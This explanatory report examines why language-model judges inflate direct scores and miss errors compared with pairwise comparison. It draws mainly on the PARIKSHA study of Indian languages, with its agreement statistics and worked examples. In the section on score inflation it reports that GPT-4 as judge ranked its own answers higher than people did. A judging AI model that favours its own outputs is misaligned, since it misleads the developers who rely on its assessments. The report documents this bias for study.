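# Direct scoring by language-model judges: inflated scores and missed errors compared with pairwise preference

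## How a language model scores one answer and how it compares two

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate another model's output. Developers use judges to rank new models, monitor deployed chatbots and produce data for further training. A judge can work in two formats. In direct scoring, also called absolute scoring, pointwise scoring or direct assessment, it receives one answer and gives it a number on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The format matters because a judge can agree with people fairly well in one format and much less in the other, even on the same answers.

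Language-model judges now do rating work that people used to do. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human rating "exceptionally slow and costly". Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text, which is of little use when a question has many good answers. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the rater instead and found that it matched people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that under 1% of those from before 2023 used language-model judges, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period they studied.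 Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people, so many judge scores are published with no human check on the task at hand.

### Scoring one answer

A direct-scoring call consists of one prompt and one reply. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of human and GPT-4 evaluation in ten Indian languages, prints its prompts in full, and they contain the usual parts. Each prompt first tells the judge to evaluate a response to a question without considering the response's length. It then gives the question, the answer, the name of the language, and finally a rubric, which describes what each score means and lists a few possible reasons for giving it. The judge replies with a whole number and a justification, which it must write in English whatever the language of the answer. Watts and colleagues scored each answer on three qualities, using a separate call for each,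 and none of the calls included another model's answer for comparison.

Most researchers record the number that the judge writes, though some average the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. There is no standard scale. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked for a score from 1 to 7, while *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), on Romanian, uses 0 to 10. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales and converted the results to a range of 1 to 7. Most judges came close to the human average, but changing only the scale could move a judge's average error by as much as 0.93 points. A prompt in either format may also include a reference answer, which is a known correct answer for the judge to check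 against.

The three qualities that Watts and colleagues scored come up often in work on judges. Linguistic acceptability is whether the text sounds right to a native speaker. Task quality is how well the answer does what the question asked. Hallucination is invented or false content. Their condensed rubrics are below.

| Score | Linguistic acceptability | Task quality | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
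| 0 | No clear sentence structure, or words that do not exist | Ignores the question | Some invented or false content |
| 1 | Understandable, with small errors or an ill-chosen word | Covers the main point but misses or adds details | None |
| 2 | Natural and idiomatic | Covers everything the question asked | Not used |

In the judge's rubric, a higher number is better for all three scores, so they add up to a total out of 5. The guidelines for human raters code hallucination the other way round, with 1 for an answer that contains even one false statement, so anyone comparing the two has to reverse one of the hallucination scales. Under the same guidelines, an answer in perfect language earns a 2 for linguistic acceptability even if it is wrong. But a wholly hallucinated answer gets a 0 for task quality, and a 2 requires that nothing in the answer is invented, so the task quality and hallucination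 scores overlap somewhat by design.

### Comparing two answers

In a pairwise call, the judge receives the question and both answers, labelled A and B, in a single prompt. The PARIKSHA prompt asks the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and linguistic acceptability together, without a separate rubric for each, and to give a justification followed by a verdict of A, B or C. C means that the answers are equally good or that both are bad. A verdict of A or B doesn't show how good the answers are either, because the winner may be excellent or only less poor than the other.

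The order of the answers can change the result, an effect called position bias. Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Their remedy was to call the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer won both times, with any other outcome counted as a tie. Another method, which needs fewer calls, is to assign positions at random so that the bias averages out over many pairs. Watts and colleagues had each model appear equally often as A and as B, and repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped to measure how often the verdict stayed the same.

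Newer judges differ widely in how much the order of the answers affects their choices. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on the same pairs in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for position A differed from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. It was 0.083 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so even a recent and capable judge still needs to be run in both orders.

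Comparison also requires more calls. With 14 models and 20 questions, there are 280 answers to score, but 91 pairs of models and therefore 1,820 comparisons. Doubling the number of models doubles the answers and roughly quadruples the pairs. Psychologists have dealt with this problem since Thurstone's law of comparative judgment in 1927. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to compare only some of the pairs and estimate the rest with a statistical model.

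That model is usually Bradley-Terry, which, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives every contestant a strength and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

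where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. (The appendix to PARIKSHA prints the two ratings in the opposite order, which would make the weaker model the favourite.) Classic Elo updates the ratings after each game. For language models, which do not improve between one comparison and the next, researchers instead look for the set of ratings that makes all the observed verdicts most probable, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. Only differences between ratings carry meaning, as Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, point out, so the zero point is arbitrary. In PARIKSHA one weak model, Llama-2 7B, stands at exactly 800 in every language. A rating of 1,300 places a model above it and leaves open whether its answers are any good.

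### Measuring agreement

The simplest test of a judge is percentage agreement, the share of items on which it gives the same score or verdict as a person. The trouble with it is that two raters who hand out mostly the same score will often match by luck. Kappa statistics correct for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa is the version for any number of raters. Its p_o is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items, and its p_e is the sum of the squares of each score's overall share of the ratings.

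Suppose two raters mark the same 100 answers as high or low. Both mark 90 of them high, and they disagree on the other ten, with each rater marking a different five low. They agree on 90% of the answers, but never on which answer is low. Each rater marks 95% of the answers high, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If they had instead both marked 45 answers high and 45 low, and disagreed on the other ten in the same way, percentage agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would drop to 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

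In practice, raters can agree on most items and still have a negative kappa. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked 100 items and said yes to 99% and 95% of them. They agreed on 94%, but their Cohen's kappa, the version for exactly two raters, was −0.02. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on court rulings, kappa was −0.11 for one quality, although 78.6% of the scores matched exactly and none differed by more than a point.

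A low kappa can have two causes. If nearly all the answers are good, there may be too few bad ones to show whether the raters can recognise them. If the answers vary in quality but the judge gives nearly all of them high marks, the low kappa reflects a real failure by the judge. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how each rater's scores are distributed.

Raw percentages can also make a judge look better than it is. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, the highest of their 21 judges. Part of the gap, though, arises because the 85% excludes pairs that people had called ties.

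Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings rather than between single verdicts. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, so if two rankings disagree on one pair, tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

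A judge can do well on rankings and poorly on single items, because its mistakes on individual answers partly cancel over hundreds of them. Kargi and Salinas tested eight judges on conversations with 55 chatbots. Kappa for single comparisons was between 0.15 and 0.23, yet the judges' rankings of the chatbots correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98 (using Spearman's coefficient, a rank correlation like tau). Tau also doesn't measure whether scores are too high. If a judge puts the models in the right order but gives each one exactly one point too many, tau is still 1.

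### Two meanings of "pairwise"

Papers use the word "pairwise" for two different procedures. In one, the judge receives both answers in the same prompt. In the other, it scores each answer alone, in separate calls, and the researcher then checks which score is higher. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, uses the second procedure for reward models, which are trained to output a number for the quality of one answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the term "pairwise scoring" for a hybrid in which the judge receives both answers together and gives each a number.

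Any of these procedures can be used to measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge ranks the better of two answers higher. Wang and colleagues follow the common convention of giving one point for the right winner and half a point for a tie. The term "pairwise comparison" properly applies only when the judge sees both answers at once.

Comparing two answers in one prompt can be about twenty percentage points more accurate than scoring them separately. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 both ways on the same 7,000 pairs. When the model scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were identical in 59.8% of pairs, partly because it used only about 20 different numbers on that scale. Pairwise accuracy, counting ties as half correct, was 60.5%. When the model saw both answers in one prompt, it declared a tie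 in 3.9% of pairs, and accuracy rose to 80.6%. So the judge could tell apart many answers to which it gave identical separate scores.

### Which uses need a score

Some uses require an absolute score. A filter that blocks poor answers needs a threshold, and so does a rule that a product may launch only if its answers average 4 out of 5. If the judge scores answers a point too high, the filter lets through some that it should block. A company that monitors one chatbot from week to week also needs absolute scores because it has no rival system to compare it with. A constant error does less harm there because a fall in quality would still show, as long as the judge stays the same. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) also lists rubric-based grading and feedback to students, along with rewards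 for training other models, as uses for absolute scores. Training often uses a number for each answer, but it doesn't always need one, since *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a method that learns from comparisons alone.

Other jobs need only a ranking. A leaderboard places models above or below each other, and the preference data that developers collect for training consist of pairs with a winner. Order is also enough when a system writes several answers to one question and keeps the best. Scoring every answer too high by the same amount does no harm there, but tied scores do. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top mark, the system chooses at random, and the answer it keeps has an average true quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90.

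## One experiment that judged the same answers both ways

To find out whether a judge does worse at direct scoring than at comparison, researchers need people and the judge to evaluate the same answers in both formats. In PARIKSHA, Watts and colleagues at Microsoft did this with the Indian data company Karya, collecting about 90,000 human ratings and 30,000 from GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other when it compared answers, but much less when it scored them one at a time.

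### The questions, the raters and the judge

The study covered Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. For each language, native speakers wrote 20 questions: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. They wrote each set independently instead of translating a common one. One Telugu question was why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

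The answers came from 30 models. Twenty were Indian-language models, most of them small open models further trained on Indian text, and ten were general models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B. Many of the Indian models work in only one language, so most languages had 12 to 15 models and Hindi had 20. With 20 questions for each of the 144 combinations of model and language, there were 2,880 answers. Watts and colleagues cut the answers off at 300 words because the raters read them on smartphones.

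Each answer received three direct scores, for a total of 8,640. Every model was also compared with every other model on every question in its language. Including pairs repeated to test the effect of order, there were 21,690 comparisons.

Three native speakers evaluated every item in both formats, and the majority judgment became the result. If all three disagreed, Watts and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie and averaged the direct scores. Karya recruits across India, focusing on rural and marginalised communities, and most of the raters had never worked with language-model output before. They received training, had to pass a screening, and earned 10 rupees per item, which took about five minutes. According to Karya's *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale*, the whole job took less than three weeks.

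The judge was GPT-4-32K, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts long prompts. It is far weaker than current models, so its exact scores are a poor guide to what a judge would give today. Newer judges have since scored some of the same answers, though.

In a March 2024 pilot, people only compared answers, while GPT-4 also scored them directly. Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores ranked the models much as its comparisons did. In Hindi, it gave GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini Pro 100 out of 100 for all three qualities. Nobody could tell whether those scores were too high, because the pilot had no human scores for comparison. The full study added them.

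### Agreement on single items

The table gives the average Fleiss' kappa for each format, both among the human raters and between people and the judge.

| Questions | Comparison, among people | Comparison, people and judge | Direct scoring, among people | Direct scoring, people and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

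The judge's kappa was 0.05 below the human level in comparisons and 0.18 below it in direct scoring. The kappa between people was only 0.05 lower in direct scoring than in comparisons. In raw percentages, people agreed with each other on 70% of items in both formats, while the judge agreed with them on 69% of comparisons and 61% of direct scores.

The difference was larger on cultural questions. In direct scoring, people agreed about as well on these questions as on the others (0.47 and 0.49), but the judge's kappa dropped from 0.37 to 0.24. The raters evidently shared some knowledge of what a good answer was that the judge either lacked or didn't use. In comparisons, the judge's kappa also fell on cultural questions, but human agreement fell too, so the judge stayed closer to the human level.

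In pairwise comparisons, people agreed with each other more than with the judge in all ten languages except Hindi and Kannada. The judge did worst in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. In direct scoring, agreement between people was similar across languages, but the judge's agreement with people was especially low in Bengali and Odia.

In both formats, the table probably makes the judge look somewhat closer to human agreement than it is. Watts and colleagues compared people with each other one by one but compared the judge with the combined human verdict, which is easier to match because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this can matter, using PARIKSHA's human scores and five judges. For task quality, the judges' correlation averaged 0.418 with individual raters and 0.519 with the mean of three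 raters. The correlation between one rater and another was 0.474, so the judges look worse than a human rater by the first method and better by the second. Both of PARIKSHA's formats compare the judge with the combined verdict, so the advantage this gives the judge doesn't explain the difference between them.

### How much higher the judge scored

Kappa doesn't show whether the judge scored too high or too low, so the total scores out of 5 are more useful for that. The averages and counts below were calculated for this report from the appendix to Watts and colleagues, which lists a human and a judge total for every model in every language. The tau values in the last two columns are as published.

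| Language | Human average | Judge average | Difference | Tau, comparison | Tau, direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odia | 1.21 | 3.17 | 1.96 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 2.05 | 3.73 | 1.68 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Gujarati | 1.96 | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Malayalam | 2.00 | 3.47 | 1.46 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Tamil | 2.41 | 3.88 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Marathi | 2.11 | 3.46 | 1.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
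| Kannada | 2.54 | 3.65 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Punjabi | 2.45 | 3.39 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Hindi | 3.49 | 4.27 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Telugu | 2.94 | 3.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| All | 2.37 | 3.64 | 1.27 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

(Differences may be off by 0.01 from the two columns beside them because of rounding.)

The judge's average was higher than the human average in every language. The judge gave a higher total than people did in 138 of the 144 combinations of model and language, the same total in three and a lower one in three.

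The judge's average scores also varied less across languages than the human averages did, ranging from 3.17 to 4.27, compared with 1.21 to 3.49. The judge gave Odia an average of 3.17 and Punjabi 3.39, so a developer with only its scores would conclude that these models write Odia almost as well as Punjabi. Human raters gave the Punjabi answers about twice as many points as the Odia answers. Each language had its own questions and raters and a slightly different set of models, so the human averages don't rank the languages precisely either, but differences between raters alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

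In 31 of the 144 combinations, the judge gave all 20 answers full marks on all three qualities, for an average of exactly 5. People never gave a whole set of answers full marks, and their averages for those same 31 sets ranged from 1.95 to 4.95. Averaged over the ten languages, the judge scored both Llama-3 70B and GPT-4 within 0.05 points of a perfect score, while people gave Llama-3 70B 4.31 and GPT-4 only 2.87.

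GPT-4's own answers were among those it scored, and Watts and colleagues found signs of bias towards them. In the comparisons, GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people ranked it. But this bias doesn't explain most of the inflation. The judge's totals were 1.87 points above the human ones for OpenAI's three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo), and still 1.11 points above for all the other models.

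The most extreme case is GPT-3.5-Turbo in Odia. People gave its 20 answers an average of 0, while the judge gave them 4.60, which is more than people gave any model in that language (the highest was 3.30, for Llama-3 70B). The judge's direct scores put GPT-3.5-Turbo fifth. When the judge compared the same answers with those of the other 13 models, it put GPT-3.5-Turbo tenth, as people did. So the judge had some means of recognising that these answers were poor, but it gave them nearly full marks when it scored them individually.

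### Agreement on rankings

Kendall's tau between the human and judge rankings averaged 0.76 for comparisons and 0.65 for direct scoring. Leaving ties aside, the judge reversed the human order for about 12% of model pairs when comparing answers and 17% or 18% when scoring them directly. The judge agreed with people more closely on rankings than on individual verdicts and scores. In Marathi, for example, it often disagreed with them about individual comparisons but still ranked the models much as they did, with a tau of 0.82.

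Pairwise comparison gave the better ranking in eight of the ten languages. In Marathi the two formats were equal, and in Telugu direct scoring was clearly better, at 0.91 against 0.70. Telugu also had the least score inflation, but low inflation doesn't guarantee a good ranking. In Punjabi the judge's scores were less inflated than in Marathi, but the ranking they produced was much worse.

The Telugu result depends heavily on two models. The judge's comparisons reversed people's order for 16 of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 models. Nine of those involve either GPT-4, which people ranked sixth and the judge ranked first, or Google's Gemma 7B, which people ranked last and the judge ranked eleventh. The judge's direct scores reversed only four pairs, partly because people also rated GPT-4 differently in the two formats. It came sixth in their comparisons but third by their direct scores,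 which is much closer to where the judge put it. The Telugu result therefore shows that comparison isn't always the safer choice, particularly when the judge is ranking its own answers, but it doesn't show that direct scoring suits some languages.

With so few models, small changes in the ranking also move tau quite a lot. In Marathi, which had 12 models, reversing one more pair lowers tau by 0.03. The average over ten languages is therefore better evidence than any single row of the table.

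### Whether the two formats had a fair test

The judge agreed with people less in direct scoring, but the labels, the screens that raters saw and some of the instructions changed between the two tests along with the format.

The kappas come from different sets of labels, so they aren't strictly comparable. Comparisons, acceptability and task quality each have three possible labels, but hallucination has two, and raters may use some labels far more than others. Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the scores, so it treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as no worse than one between 1 and 2.

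The published averages allow a rough check on how much the chance correction matters. Rearranging the kappa formula gives

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ)

Chance agreement between people and the judge works out at about 0.39 in comparisons and 0.43 in direct scoring. If it had been 0.39 in both, the kappa for direct scoring would have been about 0.36 instead of 0.31. The higher chance agreement therefore accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.18 drop in kappa, and the fall in raw agreement from 69% to 61% accounts for the rest. This estimate is approximate because it is based on averages over several languages.

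Human agreement is a useful control here because people used the same labels as the judge and still agreed 70% of the time in both formats. But in direct scoring, before giving any scores, human raters saw a checkbox for marking the answer as gibberish, which gave it the lowest score on every quality. The judge had no such checkbox and scored each quality in a separate call.

Two raters who both tick the box agree on three scores at once, which may make human agreement in direct scoring look better than it would otherwise be. The box also lowers human totals, because a rater who ticks it gives no partial credit for, say, a badly garbled answer that contains the right fact. This may have affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores in Odia. It and Llama-2 7B both have a human average of 0, but its human Elo rating is 926 and Llama-2 7B's is 800, which implies that people would prefer GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer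 about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. A scale that separated bad answers more finely might have shown that difference.

Even so, the models with the worst answers aren't the main source of the inflation. People gave an average score of 0 in 18 of the 144 combinations, and the judge gave 13 of those less than half a point. Leaving out those 18 raises the average difference between judge and people slightly, from 1.27 to 1.34 points. The box may still have lowered the scores of individual answers from better models, but averages can't isolate that effect.

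Discouraging people from declaring ties probably moved their verdicts closer to the judge's and raised the kappa for comparisons. In the pilot, people declared ties much more often than the judge did, so Watts and colleagues changed the design to reduce them. The guidelines for the full study told raters to declare a tie only if necessary and to pick the better answer when both were good. The judge's prompt had no such instruction, but the judge declared few ties anyway. The order of the answers is a less likely source of error, since people and the judge each gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when the order was reversed.

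Watts and colleagues also asked three human raters per language for feedback, and most found direct scoring harder than comparison because it took longer and required them to examine every aspect of an answer. Some found the idea of hallucination hard to grasp and had to search online to check facts. A harder task would lower any rater's agreement, but human kappa fell by much less than the judge's, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the judge's results unless the task is harder for a model than for a person.

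A more serious problem is that people and the judge had different instructions for scoring task quality. The human guidelines made truth part of the score, though they allowed a little hallucination in an answer scored 1. The judge's rubric covered only whether the answer followed the question's instructions, and none of its three levels mentioned whether the answer was true.

Suppose a question asks when a festival takes place and why people celebrate it, and a model invents both the date and the reason. A human rater following the guidelines would give the answer 0 for task quality. The judge could give it 2, because it addresses everything the question asked. Their scores would differ by the full width of the scale even though both followed their instructions. The comparison prompt, however, required the judge to consider accuracy. Some of the gap between the formats may therefore come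 from how Watts and colleagues worded the task-quality rubric, and a judge with the human guidelines might have given lower scores.

The mismatch can't explain all the inflation, because the judge also gave higher scores than people for linguistic acceptability, which doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. It also doesn't explain why the judge did worse in some languages than others, since the instructions were the same in all ten. A cleaner experiment would give people and the judge identical rubrics in direct scoring, with a gibberish option for both or neither. PARIKSHA is strong evidence that this judge scored too high under the instructions it had, but weaker evidence on how much of the drop in agreement comes from the format itself.

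### Tests with newer judges and other answers

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*, a review from July 2026, still reports PARIKSHA's kappa and tau values, alongside studies that never checked their judge against human ratings. By then, researchers had also revisited the PARIKSHA answers with newer models.

Mukherjee and colleagues took 1,182 answers in eight of the languages, each with complete scores from three people, and compared them with direct scores from five judges. These were GPT-4 and four newer models: Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured the correlation of each judge with individual raters, which avoids the easier target of a combined human score. The averages over the five judges were:

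| Quality | Judge and person | Person and person | Judge's share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucination | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

So the weak agreement in direct scoring isn't confined to one old model. The judges came closest to people on task quality, where the original instructions differed most obviously. One possible reason is that a lenient rubric can raise all the scores without much changing their order, and a uniform rise doesn't affect a correlation. The judges' scores also varied only 69% to 78% as much as a single human rater's, depending on the quality being scored.

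Telugu also stood out when Mukherjee and colleagues compared how well the judges agreed with each other and how well they agreed with people. The difference was largest in Bengali, at 0.227, and almost zero in Telugu, at 0.005. This is consistent with the very different taus for direct scoring in the two languages. But both analyses use ratings from the same people, so both would be affected if the Telugu raters happened to apply the scale much as language models do.

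Mukherjee and colleagues left PARIKSHA's comparisons out of the new analysis because there was only one judge and the orientation of the labels was faulty. If such a fault had swapped A and B throughout the original calculation, agreement would have been worse than chance, rather than the reported 0.49. The published kappa is therefore probably sound, though it is based on GPT-4 alone.

Results on other answers suggest that comparison doesn't always bring a judge's judgments close to people's. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, tested judges on health questions in Indian languages. GPT-4o's direct scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 4% of the mean, compared with 29% for people's scores. Its scores and those of Sarvam-M, an Indian model, each had a correlation of only about 0.13 with human scores, but 0.40 with each other.

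When Mukherjee and colleagues ran a larger group of judges on 2,430 pairs of these health answers, kappa was 0.128 between judges and people, compared with 0.49 in PARIKSHA, and 0.445 among the judges. The health data don't identify individual raters, so we can't calculate how well people agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement between judges and people may come from inconsistent human ratings. Even so, a developer can't assume that switching to comparison will produce the agreement found in PARIKSHA.

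In at least one case, direct scoring ranked two models correctly and pairwise comparison did not. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested models in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. On grammar, the judges' direct scores put YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B ahead of Mistral-7B (2.89 to 2.83), but their comparisons put it behind (0.444 to 0.529). Native speakers agreed with the direct scores. The direct scores differed by only 0.06 points, and the comparisons did not control for answer length, so this single case does not establish a general pattern.

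The same Bashkir scores also show inflation similar to that in PARIKSHA. Native speakers gave YandexGPT, the best model, 2.94 for grammar and GPT-2 medium, the weakest, 1.16. The judges gave them 2.89 and 2.13. Their score was about right for YandexGPT but almost a full point too high for GPT-2 medium, which shrank the difference between the two models from 1.78 points to 0.76.

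## Why direct scores come out too high

The year before PARIKSHA, some of the same Microsoft researchers found that a GPT-4 judge gave high scores to almost everything. In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), Hada, Gumma and colleagues took 7,373 texts in English and eight other languages from a writing application that also ran on GPT-4. Some were documents written from a short prompt, and the rest were summaries or continuations of other texts. Three people and the judge scored each text on five qualities: linguistic acceptability, task quality, general content quality, hallucination, and offensive or otherwise problematic content.

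On the three qualities scored from 0 to 2, the judge gave a 2 in most cases. People often did too, but the judge still gave 2s when people disagreed with each other or gave a lower score. Hada and colleagues report that people disagreed in 26% of cases for Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, and that the judge almost never gave a 0 or a 1 in those cases.

They tried a more detailed rubric, which listed possible reasons for each score. It made the judge's scores slightly less inflated, but the judge's agreement with people also fell slightly. They also tried adding up to two human-scored examples for each possible score, which made no significant difference to agreement.

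Hada and colleagues point out that, because most of the texts were good, the judge may have agreed with people either because it recognised good texts or because it gave nearly everything a 2. PARIKSHA had many more bad answers, and the judge still gave much higher scores than people did.

### How missed errors raise an average

A judge that simply misses errors will produce inflated averages, even if it has no general tendency towards high numbers. The easiest case to work through is a judge that only passes or fails each answer. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. If a share t of a system's answers is good, the judge passes sensitivity × t of them correctly. It also passes some bad answers by mistake, and these make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − t) of the total. So the judge reports:

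share passed = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity is 0.7, and a weak system produces 20 good answers and 80 bad ones. The judge passes 18 of the good answers and 24 of the bad ones, so it scores 42% of the answers as good when only 20% are. The table gives the same calculation for two better systems.

| Truly good | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Reported as good |
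|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 24% | 42% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

The weak system gains 22 points and the strong one loses six, although the judge treats both in the same way. A weak system has more bad answers for the judge to miss, while a strong one has more good answers for it to reject by mistake. The two kinds of error cancel out when

t = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

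which is 0.75 here. Below that point scores are too high, and above it they are too low. The difference between any two systems also shrinks, to (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times its true size. That factor is 0.6 in the example, so the 70 points between the weakest and the strongest system become 42. The order of the systems stays the same as long as the factor is above zero, which is one reason why a judge can rank models fairly well with badly inflated scores.

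The formula assumes that the judge has the same two rates for every system. In practice, the worst answers are often the easiest to reject, as they mostly were for the judge in PARIKSHA. Direct scoring is therefore likely to inflate scores most for systems whose bad answers look like good ones.

A study of mathematical proofs shows how the two kinds of error combine in real data. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, asked 48 experts to grade more than 1,300 university-level proofs by five models, then gave the same proofs to seven judges. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest of the seven. But it had rejected 12.3% of the valid proofs and passed 39.6% of the flawed ones, and the formula turns those rates into the reported figure:

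0.877 × 0.677 + 0.396 × 0.323 = 0.722

Of all the proofs, 12.8% were flawed ones that DeepSeek-V3 passed and 8.3% were valid ones that it rejected. It therefore misjudged 21% of the proofs, yet its overall pass rate was only 4.5 points too high.

### Passing good answers and missing bad ones

The inflation in this calculation depends on specificity being low, and several studies have measured it. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, National University of Singapore, 2025) used 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes, and the same models then judged every comment as valid or invalid. Experts checked the comments from six of the models by hand.

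Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. The 14 judges unanimously passed about 58% of the valid comments but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge, so more judges of the same kind would not have caught them.

Overall accuracy did not show the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that passed everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. The effect on differences between models was larger. The experts judged 86.5% of GPT-4's comments valid, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 3. By the formula, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would report 93.2% and 95.0%, reducing the gap from almost nine points to less than two.

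Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the most of any judge, but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the fewest. Because so few comments in the data were invalid, its estimate would have been further from the truth on average than the other judges' estimates, at about 81% valid when the true figure was 92.5%. The largest single error Jain and colleagues found was also an underestimate. One judge estimated that 75.2% of the comments by Qwen Coder Plus were valid, when 92.8% were.

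Specificity is low partly because rejecting an answer takes more work than passing it. To reject a comment on a student's program, the judge has to work out what the student meant the code to do, then check both the diagnosis and the suggested fix. If it doesn't find the flaw, the comment looks fine. The proofs that Gonzalez and colleagues studied pose the same difficulty, since a proof can be well organised and still contain one step that doesn't follow. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the flawed proofs and 90.2% of all proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, a much stronger model, still passed 38.0% of the flawed ones.

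A proof's appearance explains a small part of the inflation. Scores from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max rose slightly with the amount of mathematical typesetting in a proof (correlations of 0.16 and 0.17), but GPT-5.2 Pro's did not. The judges were just as lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues asked only for a pass or a fail, so the grading scale is not the cause.

A stricter rubric, which told GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation, hardly changed its correlation with the experts, which went from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had graded by the original rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly would have agreed with them less, which makes this weaker evidence against rubrics than it may seem. But the judges' average scores also fell very little under the stricter rubric, from 0.957 to 0.926 for proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro.

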